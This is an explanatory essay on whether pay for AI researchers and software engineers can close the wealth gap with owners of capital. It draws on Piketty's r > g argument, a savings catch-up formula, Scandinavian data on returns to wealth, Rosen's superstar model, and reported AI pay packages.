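# Pay in AI research and software engineering compared with the returns to owning capital

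## Wages, capital income and wealth

Households in a market economy get money mainly by working and by owning assets that pay an income or rise in price. AI researchers and software engineers are among the best-paid employees in the United States. Economists, investors and the workers themselves disagree about whether their pay can close the wealth gap between them and people who live off capital. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "income", "wealth" and "the gap" to mean different things.

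### Two households

Income is a flow, the money a household receives over a year, while wealth is a stock, what it has at one moment. The usual measure of wealth is net worth, which *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) defines as everything a household owns (a home, savings, retirement accounts, stocks) minus everything it owes. A household can have a lot of one and little of the other. A young surgeon with student loans may have a high income and no wealth, and a retired couple in a paid-off house may have substantial wealth and little income.

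Labour income is what a person receives for working, in cash, benefits or shares. Capital income is the dividends, interest, rent, profit and gains in price that come from owning assets.

Suppose a software engineer earns a salary of $200,000, a bonus of $30,000 and shares in her employer worth $120,000. Her total compensation, which is the sum of those three over a year, comes to $350,000, and all of it is labour income. Her net worth is $500,000, mostly a retirement account and her part of a mortgaged house. Her neighbour inherited $10 million in shares and rental flats. In an ordinary year he collects $250,000 in dividends and rent, and his assets rise 4.5% in price, which adds another $450,000. His capital income is $700,000, twice her pay. He can't spend the $450,000 without selling something or borrowing against it, but he is richer by that amount all the same. If he falls ill in March,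 the money keeps arriving. Hers depends on her going to work, and on somebody wanting the work. (Most real households are a mixture: her retirement fund pays dividends too, and he may have a job.)

Technology firms pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them, in instalments over several years. Once vested, they are like any other shares. Their value when the firm grants them is labour income, and any later gain is capital income. If an engineer's $120,000 of shares triples in value, she has made $120,000 as an employee and $240,000 as an owner.

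### Three different gaps

The narrowest comparison is between one worker and one owner, such as the engineer and her neighbour. The outcome depends on how much she saves, how much he spends, what each of them invests in, and luck. A single engineer overtaking a single heir shows that it can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The outcome also depends on how wealthy the owner is. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that owning $1 million of shares is enough to place a household above roughly 80% of American families in wealth, but that household would still have a tenth of what the neighbour has.

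Comparing technology workers and owners as groups is harder, because the groups overlap and nobody publishes a clean count of either. *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes quarterly data in which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sorts households by wealth, income, age, generation, education and race, but not by occupation. Many established technology workers presumably belong to the households between the 90th and 99th percentiles of wealth, which Beren describes as successful professionals and business owners. Those households held 36.4% of American net worth in the second quarter of 2026, more than the 32.5% held by the top 1%. But there are nine times as many of them, so the average household in the top 1% has about eight times as much wealth as the average household in their group. The average household in the top 0.1%, which holds 15% of the total, has about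 37 times as much.

The median net worth of the richest tenth of families was $3.6 million in 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026) reports an average of more than $200 million for the top 0.1%. Whether technology workers can catch up with owners depends heavily on which of these two figures is used for comparison.

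The widest comparison is between labour and capital in the whole economy. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to pay for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners, historically 20 to 40 percent in rich countries. This covers every worker, cleaners as well as AI researchers, and every owner, pension savers included. It also leaves something large out, because national accounts do not count gains in asset prices as income. American households' holdings of shares grew by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, by the figures in Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*. Price gains must account for most of a jump that size, and none of those gains appear in the labour share or the capital share. (Prices go the other way too: the same holdings shrank by $7.78 trillion in the second quarter of 2022.)

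The gap between engineers and owners of capital can narrow while the gap between labour as a whole and capital widens. This would happen if a few thousand engineers grew rich on their employers' shares, some of them joining the owners, while those employers' profits grew faster than everyone's wages. Evidence about one gap is therefore weak evidence about the other, though people often rely on it.

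### Ratios and dollars

Each of the comparisons between people can also use either the relative gap, which is the ratio between two fortunes, or the absolute gap, which is the difference in dollars. The relative gap can shrink while the absolute gap grows. The engineer starts with $500,000 and her neighbour with $10 million, so he has 20 times as much, or $9.5 million more. If she has $2 million some years later and he has $16 million, he has only 8 times as much, but $14 million more.

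When a small fortune grows faster than a large one, the difference in dollars usually still widens at first. The net worth of the top 1% rose 10.5%, from $49.8 trillion to $55.0 trillion, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). A household with $1 million had to gain about $105,000 that year to keep its ratio to that group, and even then the difference in dollars widened. Near the very top, the gap has been growing both as a ratio and in dollars. Osmonbekov reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%.

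### How unequally Americans hold income, wealth and shares

Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same amount and approaches 1 as a single household comes to have everything. It equals the average difference between two households picked at random, divided by twice the mean. At 0.42, two random households differ by 84% of the mean on average, and at 0.75 they differ by 150%.

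In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell gives US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and estimates well over 0.9 for ownership of public stock. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell also says that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth.

Newer data make it possible to check the wealth and stock figures. The table gives shares of net worth from Beren, and figures for stocks and mutual funds from Beren, Liverance and the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The stock figures for the two middle groups come from subtraction.

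| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of net worth, 2026 | Share of stocks and funds outside retirement accounts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | about 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

One can calculate a Gini coefficient from such a table by assuming that all households in a group hold the same amount. The calculation multiplies each group's fraction of all households by the sum of two cumulative shares: the share held by all poorer groups, and that share plus the group's own. It then adds up these products and subtracts the total from 1. The result is 0.75 for net worth and 0.87 for stocks and funds.

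Trammell used the same method on 2023 figures for stocks and got a Gini coefficient of 0.9. This is a lower bound, although Trammell cautions that it is not. The method spreads each group's holdings evenly among its members, and moving assets from those with more to those with less cannot raise a Gini coefficient. For wealth, Trammell first cited 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and lowered the figure to 0.75 in January 2026 after UBS took the report offline. On the Federal Reserve's data, 0.75 is also a lower bound because it excludes inequality within each group, so the true figure is higher and 0.83 may have been closer. The true value for stocks is probably above 0.9, since the top 1% includes both people with a few million dollars and people with many billions.

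According to Trammell, 42% of Americans owned no stock of any kind in 2022. The Federal Reserve interviews families about their finances every three years. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share owning any stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, fell from 58% in the 2022 survey to 56% in the 2025 survey, leaving 44% with none. Only 19% own individual shares outright. Among those families, the median holding is $30,000 and the mean is $524,300, so a small number of very large portfolios account for most of the money.

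Who owns shares matters so much because richer and poorer households hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, according to Trammell. The top 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). That is 53% of their total wealth, which the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) puts at $25.1 trillion. The top therefore gains most when share prices rise, and a fall in house prices does the most damage at the bottom. The bottom half's share of wealth was 3.5% in 1989, fell below 1% after the housing crash and has only partly recovered. The Federal Reserve's "corporate equities" also cover privately held corporations, according to its *DFA* page, so in principle they include an employee's stake in an unlisted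 AI company.

Income and wealth inequality appear to have moved in opposite directions recently. Between the Federal Reserve's 2022 and 2025 surveys, median family income rose 7% after inflation and mean income fell 6%. Its *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) concludes that income inequality decreased slightly. In the Federal Reserve's separate quarterly series, the top 1% reached their largest share of wealth since the series began in 1989. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains. The quarterly figures are somewhat uncertain, because the Federal Reserve uses the three-yearly survey to divide national totals among groups and has to forecast the split for quarters after the latest survey. The two results are still compatible, since a boom in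 share prices can make wealth less equal even as pay becomes more equal.

### Four positions

Some people hold that salaries cannot catch up with capital, because a large fortune earns more in a year than even a very well-paid employee can save. Others reply that people with scarce skills can earn enough to catch up, because companies compete fiercely for the few who can build the best AI systems. Advocates of equity pay, meaning pay in the employer's shares, argue that it makes workers owners, who gain when share prices rise. Trammell holds that AI capital (the chips, data centres and models that do work people did or could do) will eventually replace skilled labour and leave ownership as almost the only source of income.

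The dispute over salaries depends on what return large fortunes earn and how much of that return their owners spend, compared with how much a worker can save. The argument from scarce skill depends on the AI wage premium, the percentage by which AI work pays more than comparable work, and above all on how many people receive the very large pay packages reported in the news. For equity pay, the questions are how many employees end up with shares worth a fortune, and whether today's large fortunes came from such shares, from founding a company or from inheritance.

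Trammell's claim is mostly about the future, so it is the hardest to test. He accepts that labour and capital have so far complemented each other, so that more machines have meant higher wages, and he declines to predict when that will end. Researchers can already check whether AI is raising or lowering pay in software and AI research, and whether income in the wider economy is moving from workers to owners.

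Some of these positions are compatible. Gardels, in *Wages Vs. Wealth In The Coming AI Boom*, fears that people who live only from their labour will fall ever further behind, so he wants them to seek capital gains as well as wages. Trammell similarly advises anyone who wants a share of an automated economy to accumulate capital early and to get into private AI firms or start one. A researcher who expects AI to replace her therefore has a strong reason to take her pay in shares.

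## The case that salaries cannot catch up with capital

The French economist Thomas Piketty made the best-known version of this case in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. He compares r, the yearly rate of return on wealth, with g, the yearly growth rate of the economy, which earnings roughly follow in the long run. If r is 5% and g is 1%, a fortune whose owner reinvests everything doubles in about 14 years, while earnings take about 70 years to double. Existing wealth therefore grows faster than the pay everybody else has to save from. In Trammell's summary of the argument, two other tendencies widen the gap. The rich save a larger part of their income, and they earn higher returns because they can hire better money managers and get into more kinds of investment.

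### What r > g implies

Liberty Street Economics' *A Discussion of Thomas Piketty’s Capital in the Twenty‑First Century* (2015) describes the book's forecast as a return to the very high wealth inequality of the early Industrial Revolution. Piketty (2015) is more careful in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. He points out that the return on capital (r) exceeds the growth rate (g) in the most common economic models, including ones where everybody owns an equal share of the capital, so r > g can't create inequality on its own. It does reduce how much owners have to save, because they can keep pace with the economy by reinvesting only a fraction g/r of their capital income. If r is 5% and g is 1%, an owner can reinvest 20% and spend the other 80%, and his family will still be as rich relative to everyone else in a hundred years.

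The inequality comes from differences in luck and temperament. Some families invest well and others go bankrupt, and families also differ in wages, thrift and number of children. A bigger gap between r and g magnifies these differences and makes them last longer. In Piketty's simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the "inverted Pareto coefficient", which is the average wealth of everyone above some high threshold divided by that threshold, from 2.28 to 3.25. The average fortune among people with more than $10 million would therefore rise from $22.8 million to $32.5 million. Piketty equates this change with the top 1%'s share of all wealth rising from 20–30% to 50–60%, its level in Europe before the First World War. One point has a large effect because it compounds over a generation.

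High wages are among the shocks in this model, so some workers climb to the top and some heirs drop out. A wide gap between r and g makes both rarer. Piketty also says that r > g is not useful for explaining unequal pay, and he attributes most of the rise in top American incomes between 1980 and 2010 to labour earnings. His theory is therefore compatible with some engineers getting very rich.

### The catch-up condition

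Suppose the owner starts with wealth W and reinvests everything. The worker starts with nothing, saves S in her first year, and increases her savings by g each year as her pay rises. Both earn r. After n years his fortune is W(1 + r)ⁿ. Her first year's savings have had n − 1 years to grow, so they are worth S(1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹. Her second year's are worth S(1 + g)(1 + r)ⁿ⁻², and so on. This is a geometric series, and it adds up to

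S × [(1 + r)ⁿ − (1 + g)ⁿ] / (r − g)

Dividing by his fortune gives the ratio of her wealth to his:

S / [(r − g)W] × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))ⁿ]

If r is greater than g, the part in the last square brackets starts at zero and creeps up towards 1. The ratio therefore approaches S/((r − g)W) and never exceeds it. She overtakes him if S is greater than (r − g)W. If S is smaller, he stays ahead however long she works. (If r is no greater than g there is no ceiling, and she always gets there in the end.)

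The threshold, (r − g)W, is the amount the owner could spend in the first year, and increase in line with wages every year after, while his fortune kept pace with the economy. To catch an owner who spends nothing, she has to save more than he could spend in this way.

Let W be $10 million, the fortune of the neighbour in the earlier example, and let r be 5% after inflation. If the engineer saves a constant $100,000 a year, after 30 years she has $6.6 million and he has $43.2 million. She has reached about 15% of his wealth, and her ceiling is 20%. The gap between them has grown from $10 million to $36.6 million. If her savings grow by 2% a year, she reaches 19% after 30 years and her ceiling rises to one third. The $500,000 she already owned in the earlier example would add only five percentage points to each of these percentages, because it grows at the same rate as his money.

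A worker who saves $1 million a year catches up with the capital owner in the fifteenth year, when each has a little over $20 million. To catch up at all, she must save more than $500,000 a year if her savings are constant, or more than $300,000 in the first year if they grow by 2% a year. An engineer whose total compensation is $350,000 can't save either amount after tax.

The savings needed to catch up rise in proportion to the size of the fortune. The same engineer, saving $100,000 a year, overtakes the owner of $1 million in the fifteenth year. Catching up with $1 billion takes constant savings of more than $50 million a year. Salaries can therefore catch up with small fortunes, but ordinary technology pay can't catch up with $10 million, and almost no salary can catch up with a billionaire who reinvests.

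### Spending, careers, housing and taxes

Real owners spend some of their wealth. If the neighbour spends 2% of his each year, it grows at 3% instead of 5%, and the engineer who saves a constant $100,000 a year catches up after about 85 years. Her wealth is no longer limited to a fraction of his, because her savings grow faster. But this assumes that she never spends any of her savings. If she also spends 2% of her wealth each year, it can never exceed one third of his.

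Evidence on how much the very rich spend is indirect. Piketty cites *Forbes*-type rankings in which the largest fortunes grew by 6–7% a year after inflation, compared with 1–2% for average wealth. Growth that fast leaves little room for heavy spending. He also argues that personal consumption is a tiny fraction of a large fortune, and that most of what such owners spend buys influence, prestige and power. The rankings probably overstate how fast a typical fortune grows, because people whose wealth shrinks drop off the list and newcomers replace them.

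Careers are also much shorter than 85 years. The table shows how much a worker who starts with nothing would have to save in the first year to catch up with the $10 million owner by a given year, if he reinvests everything and r is 5%.

| Years of saving | Constant savings | Savings growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,295,000 | $1,192,000 |
| 20 | $802,000 | $682,000 |
| 30 | $650,000 | $516,000 |
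| 40 | $583,000 | $437,000 |
| No limit | $500,000 | $300,000 |

A few years of very high pay have a lasting but limited effect. Someone who saves $1 million a year for five years and then spends all her wages reaches 43% of the owner's wealth, and she stays at that share as long as neither of them spends from their capital.

Technology jobs cluster in expensive cities, where housing costs reduce what she can save. If she saves $100,000 a year, an extra $3,000 a month in rent cuts that to $64,000 and lowers the ceiling from 20% to about 13%. If the neighbour owns the flat, that rent is his capital income. If she buys a home instead, the part of each mortgage payment that repays the loan adds to her net worth.

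When savings are constant, taxing pay and returns at the same rate lowers S and r in the same proportion and does not change the condition. But the rates may be far from equal. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) matched the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to tax returns. They estimate that all taxes together took 24% of this group's economic income in 2018–2020, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for people with the highest labour incomes. One reason is that the corporations the 400 own paid out little in dividends, and an owner who neither receives dividends nor sells shares owes little individual income tax. Another is that their other businesses, on average, reported losses for tax purposes while making book profits.

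With a 45% tax on pay and a 24% tax on everyone's returns, r falls to 3.8% and the threshold falls to $380,000 a year. But saving $380,000 takes $691,000 of pre-tax pay on top of what she needs to live. Without taxes, reaching the threshold would take $500,000. This calculation probably exaggerates the engineer's disadvantage against a neighbour with $10 million, since he isn't in the *Forbes* 400 and may well pay a higher rate than its members. The Cato Institute also disputes the estimates, arguing that they rest on flawed methods and that, after corrections, the American system remains highly progressive.

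### Whether larger fortunes earn higher returns

So far the owner and the worker have earned the same return. If he earns 7% and she earns 5%, she never catches up, even if she saves $1 million a year. Her wealth reaches 88% of his after 26 years and then falls further behind. A worker who saves $100,000 a year reaches at most about 9%. A lasting two-point difference in returns would therefore settle the question in the owner's favour, so it matters whether such differences exist.

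Norway has unusually good data on returns to wealth because its wealth tax requires people to report what they own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses the tax records of every Norwegian taxpayer from 2004 to 2015. The average return on net worth was 3.8% a year after inflation. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

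That 18-point difference is a poor guide to the gap in returns between engineers and richer people, because people at the 10th percentile owe more than they own, and interest on their debts makes their returns heavily negative. For financial wealth alone, which leaves out debts, homes and private businesses, the difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles was only 1.6 points. Returns on net worth do rise more steeply with wealth among the richest fifth, mainly because of private businesses. These returned 10.4% a year on average, compared with 4.2% for shares and other risky financial assets. But the median return on a private business was 0.5%, so a minority of very successful firms pulled up the average.

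*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) studied the whole population of Sweden from 2000 to 2007. It estimated the return each household could expect given the risks in its portfolio, because a few years of actual returns contain a lot of noise. The expected return on net worth was nearly flat between the 30th and 90th percentiles of net worth, at 4.5–5% above the risk-free rate, partly because mortgages magnify the expected gains on a home by more than they cost. In the top 0.01% it was 8.3%. On assets before subtracting debts, the expected return was 4.9% for households between the top 10% and the top 5%, 6.2% for those between the top 1% and the top 0.5%, and 7.9% for the top 0.01%. An established engineer in the first of these groups would have an expected return 1.3 percentage points lower than a neighbour in the second.

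Both studies find that returns rise with wealth, but they explain this differently. Bach and colleagues attribute most of the difference in returns to systematic risk, the risk of losses that hit the whole market at once, for which investors receive a higher average return. They found no sign that rich Swedes were better at picking shares or private companies. They also found that wealthier American foundations earned higher returns over 28 years, but that exposure to the stock market fully explained the difference. This weakens one of Piketty's arguments, repeated by Trammell, that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns because they could afford better managers.

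Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters but think skill and information matter too. They tested this on bank deposits small enough for the government to insure in full, where risk can't explain differences in returns. Some people still earned persistently higher returns than others. Better-educated people tended to use banks that paid higher rates, and larger deposits also earned higher rates.

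Bach and colleagues reply that the services depositors receive from their banks should count as part of the return. Fagereng and colleagues answer that Norwegian banks charge for such services separately. Private businesses are a bigger problem for the Norwegian results. Fagereng and colleagues divide a firm's accounting earnings by its value for tax purposes, and they acknowledge that the return looks too high if the tax value is too low. Norwegian households also own few listed shares, so stock market risk is a weaker explanation there than it would be in the United States. The deposit test is convincing evidence that skill exists, but the skill needed to choose a better bank account is very different from the skill needed to multiply a fortune. The Swedish explanation seems better supported for the top of the distribution.

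An engineer can take on market risk by buying a share fund, and if education helps, she probably already has it. But she can't easily buy into private firms. Trammell says that these firms' part of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and that young firms often grow fastest while only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. An engineer at such a firm may have access to that growth, but through her shares rather than her salary.

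The average return at the top also overstates what a typical very rich household can count on. Volatility lowers the rate at which money compounds by roughly half the variance of the yearly return. In Sweden, the risk specific to a household's own holdings had a yearly volatility of 27.5% in the top 0.01%, which lowers annual growth by nearly four percentage points. In the ninth decile it was 6%, which reduces growth by about 0.2 points. On this measure, most of the extra return at the very top goes to a few big winners, and many other large fortunes grow no faster than an ordinary professional's retirement account.

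Heirs inherit wealth more reliably than they inherit high returns. In the Norwegian data, a father who ranks ten percentiles higher for returns on net worth has children who rank about 1.6 percentiles higher, and the link is even weaker for fathers with exceptional returns. But the link between parents' and children's wealth gets stronger at the top. Estate tax does little to weaken it in the United States. Balkir and colleagues find that the tax took 0.8% of the wealth of married members of the *Forbes* 400 group who died, and 7% for single members. Dividing a fortune among children slows its growth per heir, by about 2 percentage points a year if each share halves every 35 years. But the engineer's savings are divided among her children too, so division helps her family catch up only if the heir's family has more children.

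### Whether accumulation lowers the return

The formula treats r as fixed. This is reasonable for one engineer and one neighbour, whose savings are far too small to move markets, but it may be wrong for owners as a group. The more capital an economy has per worker, the less another machine adds to production, and the more valuable each worker becomes. *Why Inheritance Is Not a Problem* (Mankiw, 2014) applies this to inheritance, arguing that what rich families save pays for investment, which lowers the return on capital and raises wages.

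Trammell compares owners of capital to people who own the wells in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone who drinks it benefits. He thinks capital has worked like this so far, so that inequality from accumulation alone has tended to correct itself. Capital's share of income has stayed roughly constant for centuries, though capital has grown enormously. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. He also cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

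Piketty's data for recent decades suggest the opposite, since both the amount of capital relative to income and capital's share of income rose. The simplest explanation would be that capital can easily replace workers, but Piketty puts more weight on property prices, energy and changes in bargaining power. Trammell's criticism therefore applies more to the simple model than to Piketty's own interpretation of the evidence.

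If returns do fall, the catch-up condition becomes easier to meet. With g at 2%, a drop in r from 5% to 4% lowers the savings threshold for catching up with the $10 million fortune from $300,000 a year to $200,000, and higher wages make it easier to save that much. At Norway's average return of 3.8%, the threshold would be $180,000. Some senior engineers could save that much, though at such a low return they would need many decades to catch up.

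But falling returns need not make wealth more equal. *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality* models an economy in which wealth is a luxury good, something people want more of for its own sake as they get richer. Inequality tends to rise whenever r exceeds g, and the economy moves towards extreme wealth inequality. It also eventually accumulates so much capital that wages are high and ordinary households consume as much as the economy can sustain. Accumulation by the rich can therefore make workers much better off without narrowing the wealth gap between them.

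## The case that scarce skill commands enough pay

The catch-up condition rules out overtaking a $10 million fortune on ordinary technology pay, but not on much higher pay. Someone who saves $5 million a year passes the fortune's owner in her third year, even if he spends nothing. People who think scarce skill pays enough point to AI researchers, for whom companies have reportedly bid that much and far more. They argue that only a few people can make a leading AI model noticeably better, and that those few can demand a large share of what the model earns.

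Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in the interview transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that paying one person $100 million over four years is "pretty cheap" if they make the company's models 1% or 5% cheaper to run, because the saving is so valuable. That package costs $25 million a year, which a 1% saving covers if a company spends at least $2.5 billion a year on running its models.

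So an employer could afford the money, but the next-best candidate may be nearly as good and willing to work for much less. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why employers still pay one person so much more.

### Rosen's superstar effect

According to the Minneapolis Fed's summary, Rosen's paper "The Economics of Superstars" begins with the puzzle that first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, though most of the audience could detect only minor differences between them. His explanation, now called the superstar effect, requires two conditions.

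Scarce skill can command high pay for two reasons. The first is that a person's work can reach a large market at little extra cost. A singer makes a recording once, whether a thousand people hear it or ten million, while a plumber has to mend each sink separately. The second is that quantity can't replace quality. Several mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one, and patients would pay well over 10% more for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives.

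A small model shows how the second condition affects prices. Suppose a listener pays p for a concert ticket and gives up an evening worth s to her. Competition pushes the full cost per unit of the singer's quality z, (p + s)/z, to the same level v for every singer, because nobody buys from one who offers less for the money. The ticket price is therefore p = vz − s. Let v be $1 and s be $40. A singer of quality 100 can charge $60, and one of quality 110 can charge $70. The second singer is 10% better and can charge 17% more, because the listener gives up the same $40 evening for either concert.

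Serving more listeners costs little, so the better singer also takes a larger part of the audience. If she sells three times as many tickets as her rival at a price 17% higher, her revenue is about three and a half times as large. If she could not reach more listeners than her rival, she would earn only 17% more, and she might not earn even that if listeners were happy to accept two lesser singers in her place.

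Adler (2005) writes in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how talent and success are related. In his theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know her work and can discuss it with others, so audiences gather around whoever is already famous, and a star can earn far more than someone equally talented. An AI company can judge a researcher better than a fan can judge a singer, but hundreds of people may work on a model, and outsiders can't easily tell who deserves the credit. Some of the highest offers may therefore reward fame.

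### Scarce experiments and scarce judgement

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, applies Rosen's model to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Their work can reach nearly a billion people because the same few models serve everyone who uses ChatGPT.

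Epoch AI argues that labs can't easily make up for less skilled researchers by hiring more of them, because labs have only enough computing power to run a few large experiments. In its example, a lab can run ten at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, since they find the same two insights.

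The strength of this argument depends on what the superstar is better at. If she is better at choosing experiments, limited computing power is enough to make it work. A lab with ten slots and any number of very good researchers still gets two useful results, and it would need fifteen slots to get three. A full experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market for AI talent. At that price, the five extra experiments would cost $70 million, so a lab could pay the superstar tens of millions and still save money.

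If the superstar is better at interpreting results, the example also depends on very good researchers all noticing the same things. If each instead found two insights at random, a pair would find an average of 3.6 different insights, more than the superstar's three. Real researchers presumably fall between these two cases. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers differ somewhat in what they work on and that nobody has a good way to measure their quality. It also notes that another superstar may add little to a lab that already has several.

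Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* gives nearly the opposite reason for the same high pay. The investment firm argues that talent has become the bottleneck because computing power is more abundant. Both explanations can be right up to a point, since a lab with more chips loses more when somebody uses them badly. But a lab with enough chips to try every promising idea would have less need for people who can guess which ones will work.

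### Why the researcher gets the money

Even a rare skill commands high pay only if employers compete for it. Suppose a researcher is worth $70 million to one lab and could earn $1 million anywhere else. The lab can hire her for slightly over $1 million and keep the rest of the value. If a second lab values her at $60 million, the first has to offer at least that much to hire her, about sixty times as much for the same skill.

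Labs may also bid for a researcher to keep her away from a rival. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, argues that employers base their bids on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. 宁 adds that the premium goes to whichever position is currently the narrowest bottleneck in building models, so a researcher's price can fall when the bottleneck moves, even if she is as able as before.

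Labs pay researchers partly for knowing the results of experiments that competitors haven't run and would have to spend a fortune to repeat. 华尔街见闻 reports that this knowledge is called "recipes" in China and includes how large to make a model, how to mix the data, and which tricks matter. One headhunter estimates that about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pre-training, the costly first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

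Researchers can easily lose the bargaining power that a recipe gives them, because the recipe spreads when people change jobs. Some candidates also give details away in interviews before they have an offer. The recipe came from experiments that the previous employer paid for, so a researcher who sells it collects some of the return on that company's capital. Employers can object, and Apple is suing OpenAI over confidential information that Apple says OpenAI extracted from job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

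### Reported offers and confirmed pay

The best-known offers came from Meta, which set out in mid-2025 to staff a new "superintelligence" laboratory. According to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), Meta first offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a start-up, about $125 million in stock and cash over four years. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), citing the *New York Times*, gives the final deal as $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Deitke confirmed to GeekWire that he had moved to Meta, but the amount rests on the *Times*'s reporting.

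The evidence for the largest figure is weaker. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* reports that Meta's spokesman called this "inaccurate and ridiculous". According to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving after less than a year*, $1.5 billion was the total if every bonus and share paid out in full. Tulloch turned the offer down, joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed sum, and was reportedly leaving for Anthropic by September 2026.

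Other reports suggest lower pay for most of the recruits. The Decoder (2025) relays a *Wired* report that Meta offered up to $300 million over four years, with at least ten such offers going to OpenAI employees. But *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* states that none of the ten people who moved from OpenAI had an offer of $300 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, implied that only a few candidates for very senior roles might have had offers of around $100 million, and said these were not sign-on bonuses. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* reports his remarks and adds that most of Meta's named officers have earned $20 million to $24 million a year. Packages in the tens of millions were more typical for elite researchers, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025), and that is the safer figure, though perhaps a handful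 of people were far above it.

Figures for AI pay in China are no more reliable. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top annual packages at 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), while 华尔街见闻 reports that a few people at each company get more than 100 million yuan. Such numbers come largely from recruiters, who may benefit from talking up pay.

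Meta's packages combine a signing bonus, a salary and shares, and the shares are the largest part. The company typically ties the shares to performance and may spread them over more than four years, so people who leave early can lose most of the reported amount. Ruoming Pang joined Meta from Apple in July 2025 on a package reported at more than $200 million, which depended on milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* reports that he left for OpenAI about seven months later. Even if $200 million had vested evenly over four years, he would have received about $29 million in seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows what he received, or what OpenAI paid him to move.

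Some of the pay offered to recruits replaces shares they gave up at their previous employer, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. If a researcher forfeits $40 million of stock to accept a $100 million package, she gains only $60 million by moving.

### Hiring the staff without buying the company

Companies also pay for talent through deals that Sanders and Schneier (2026) call "reverse-acquihires" in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*. The buyer hires a start-up's star employees without acquiring the company, though it often pays for a licence or a minority stake. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2025) described this as a change of strategy for Meta, which had largely avoided big investments in start-ups.

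These sums are evidence that buyers value a small team very highly, but they are a poor measure of pay. Most of the money goes to the start-up's owners, its investors and founders, so a founder who gets rich this way does so largely as an owner. Ordinary employees may get little, because the people who made the company valuable have left and the options of those who stay can become worthless.

### What it means for everyone else

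Rosen's model explains high pay for a few people but gives little reason to expect it for the median engineer. If she works for a large platform, her code may also reach a billion users, but she can't charge for that reach because her employer could have given the task to somebody equally capable. Serval, an AI start-up trying to fill 100 engineering jobs, was offering a $30,000 signing bonus in late 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). That is a good bonus, but it is less than a thousandth of the first-year maximum in Deitke's reported deal.

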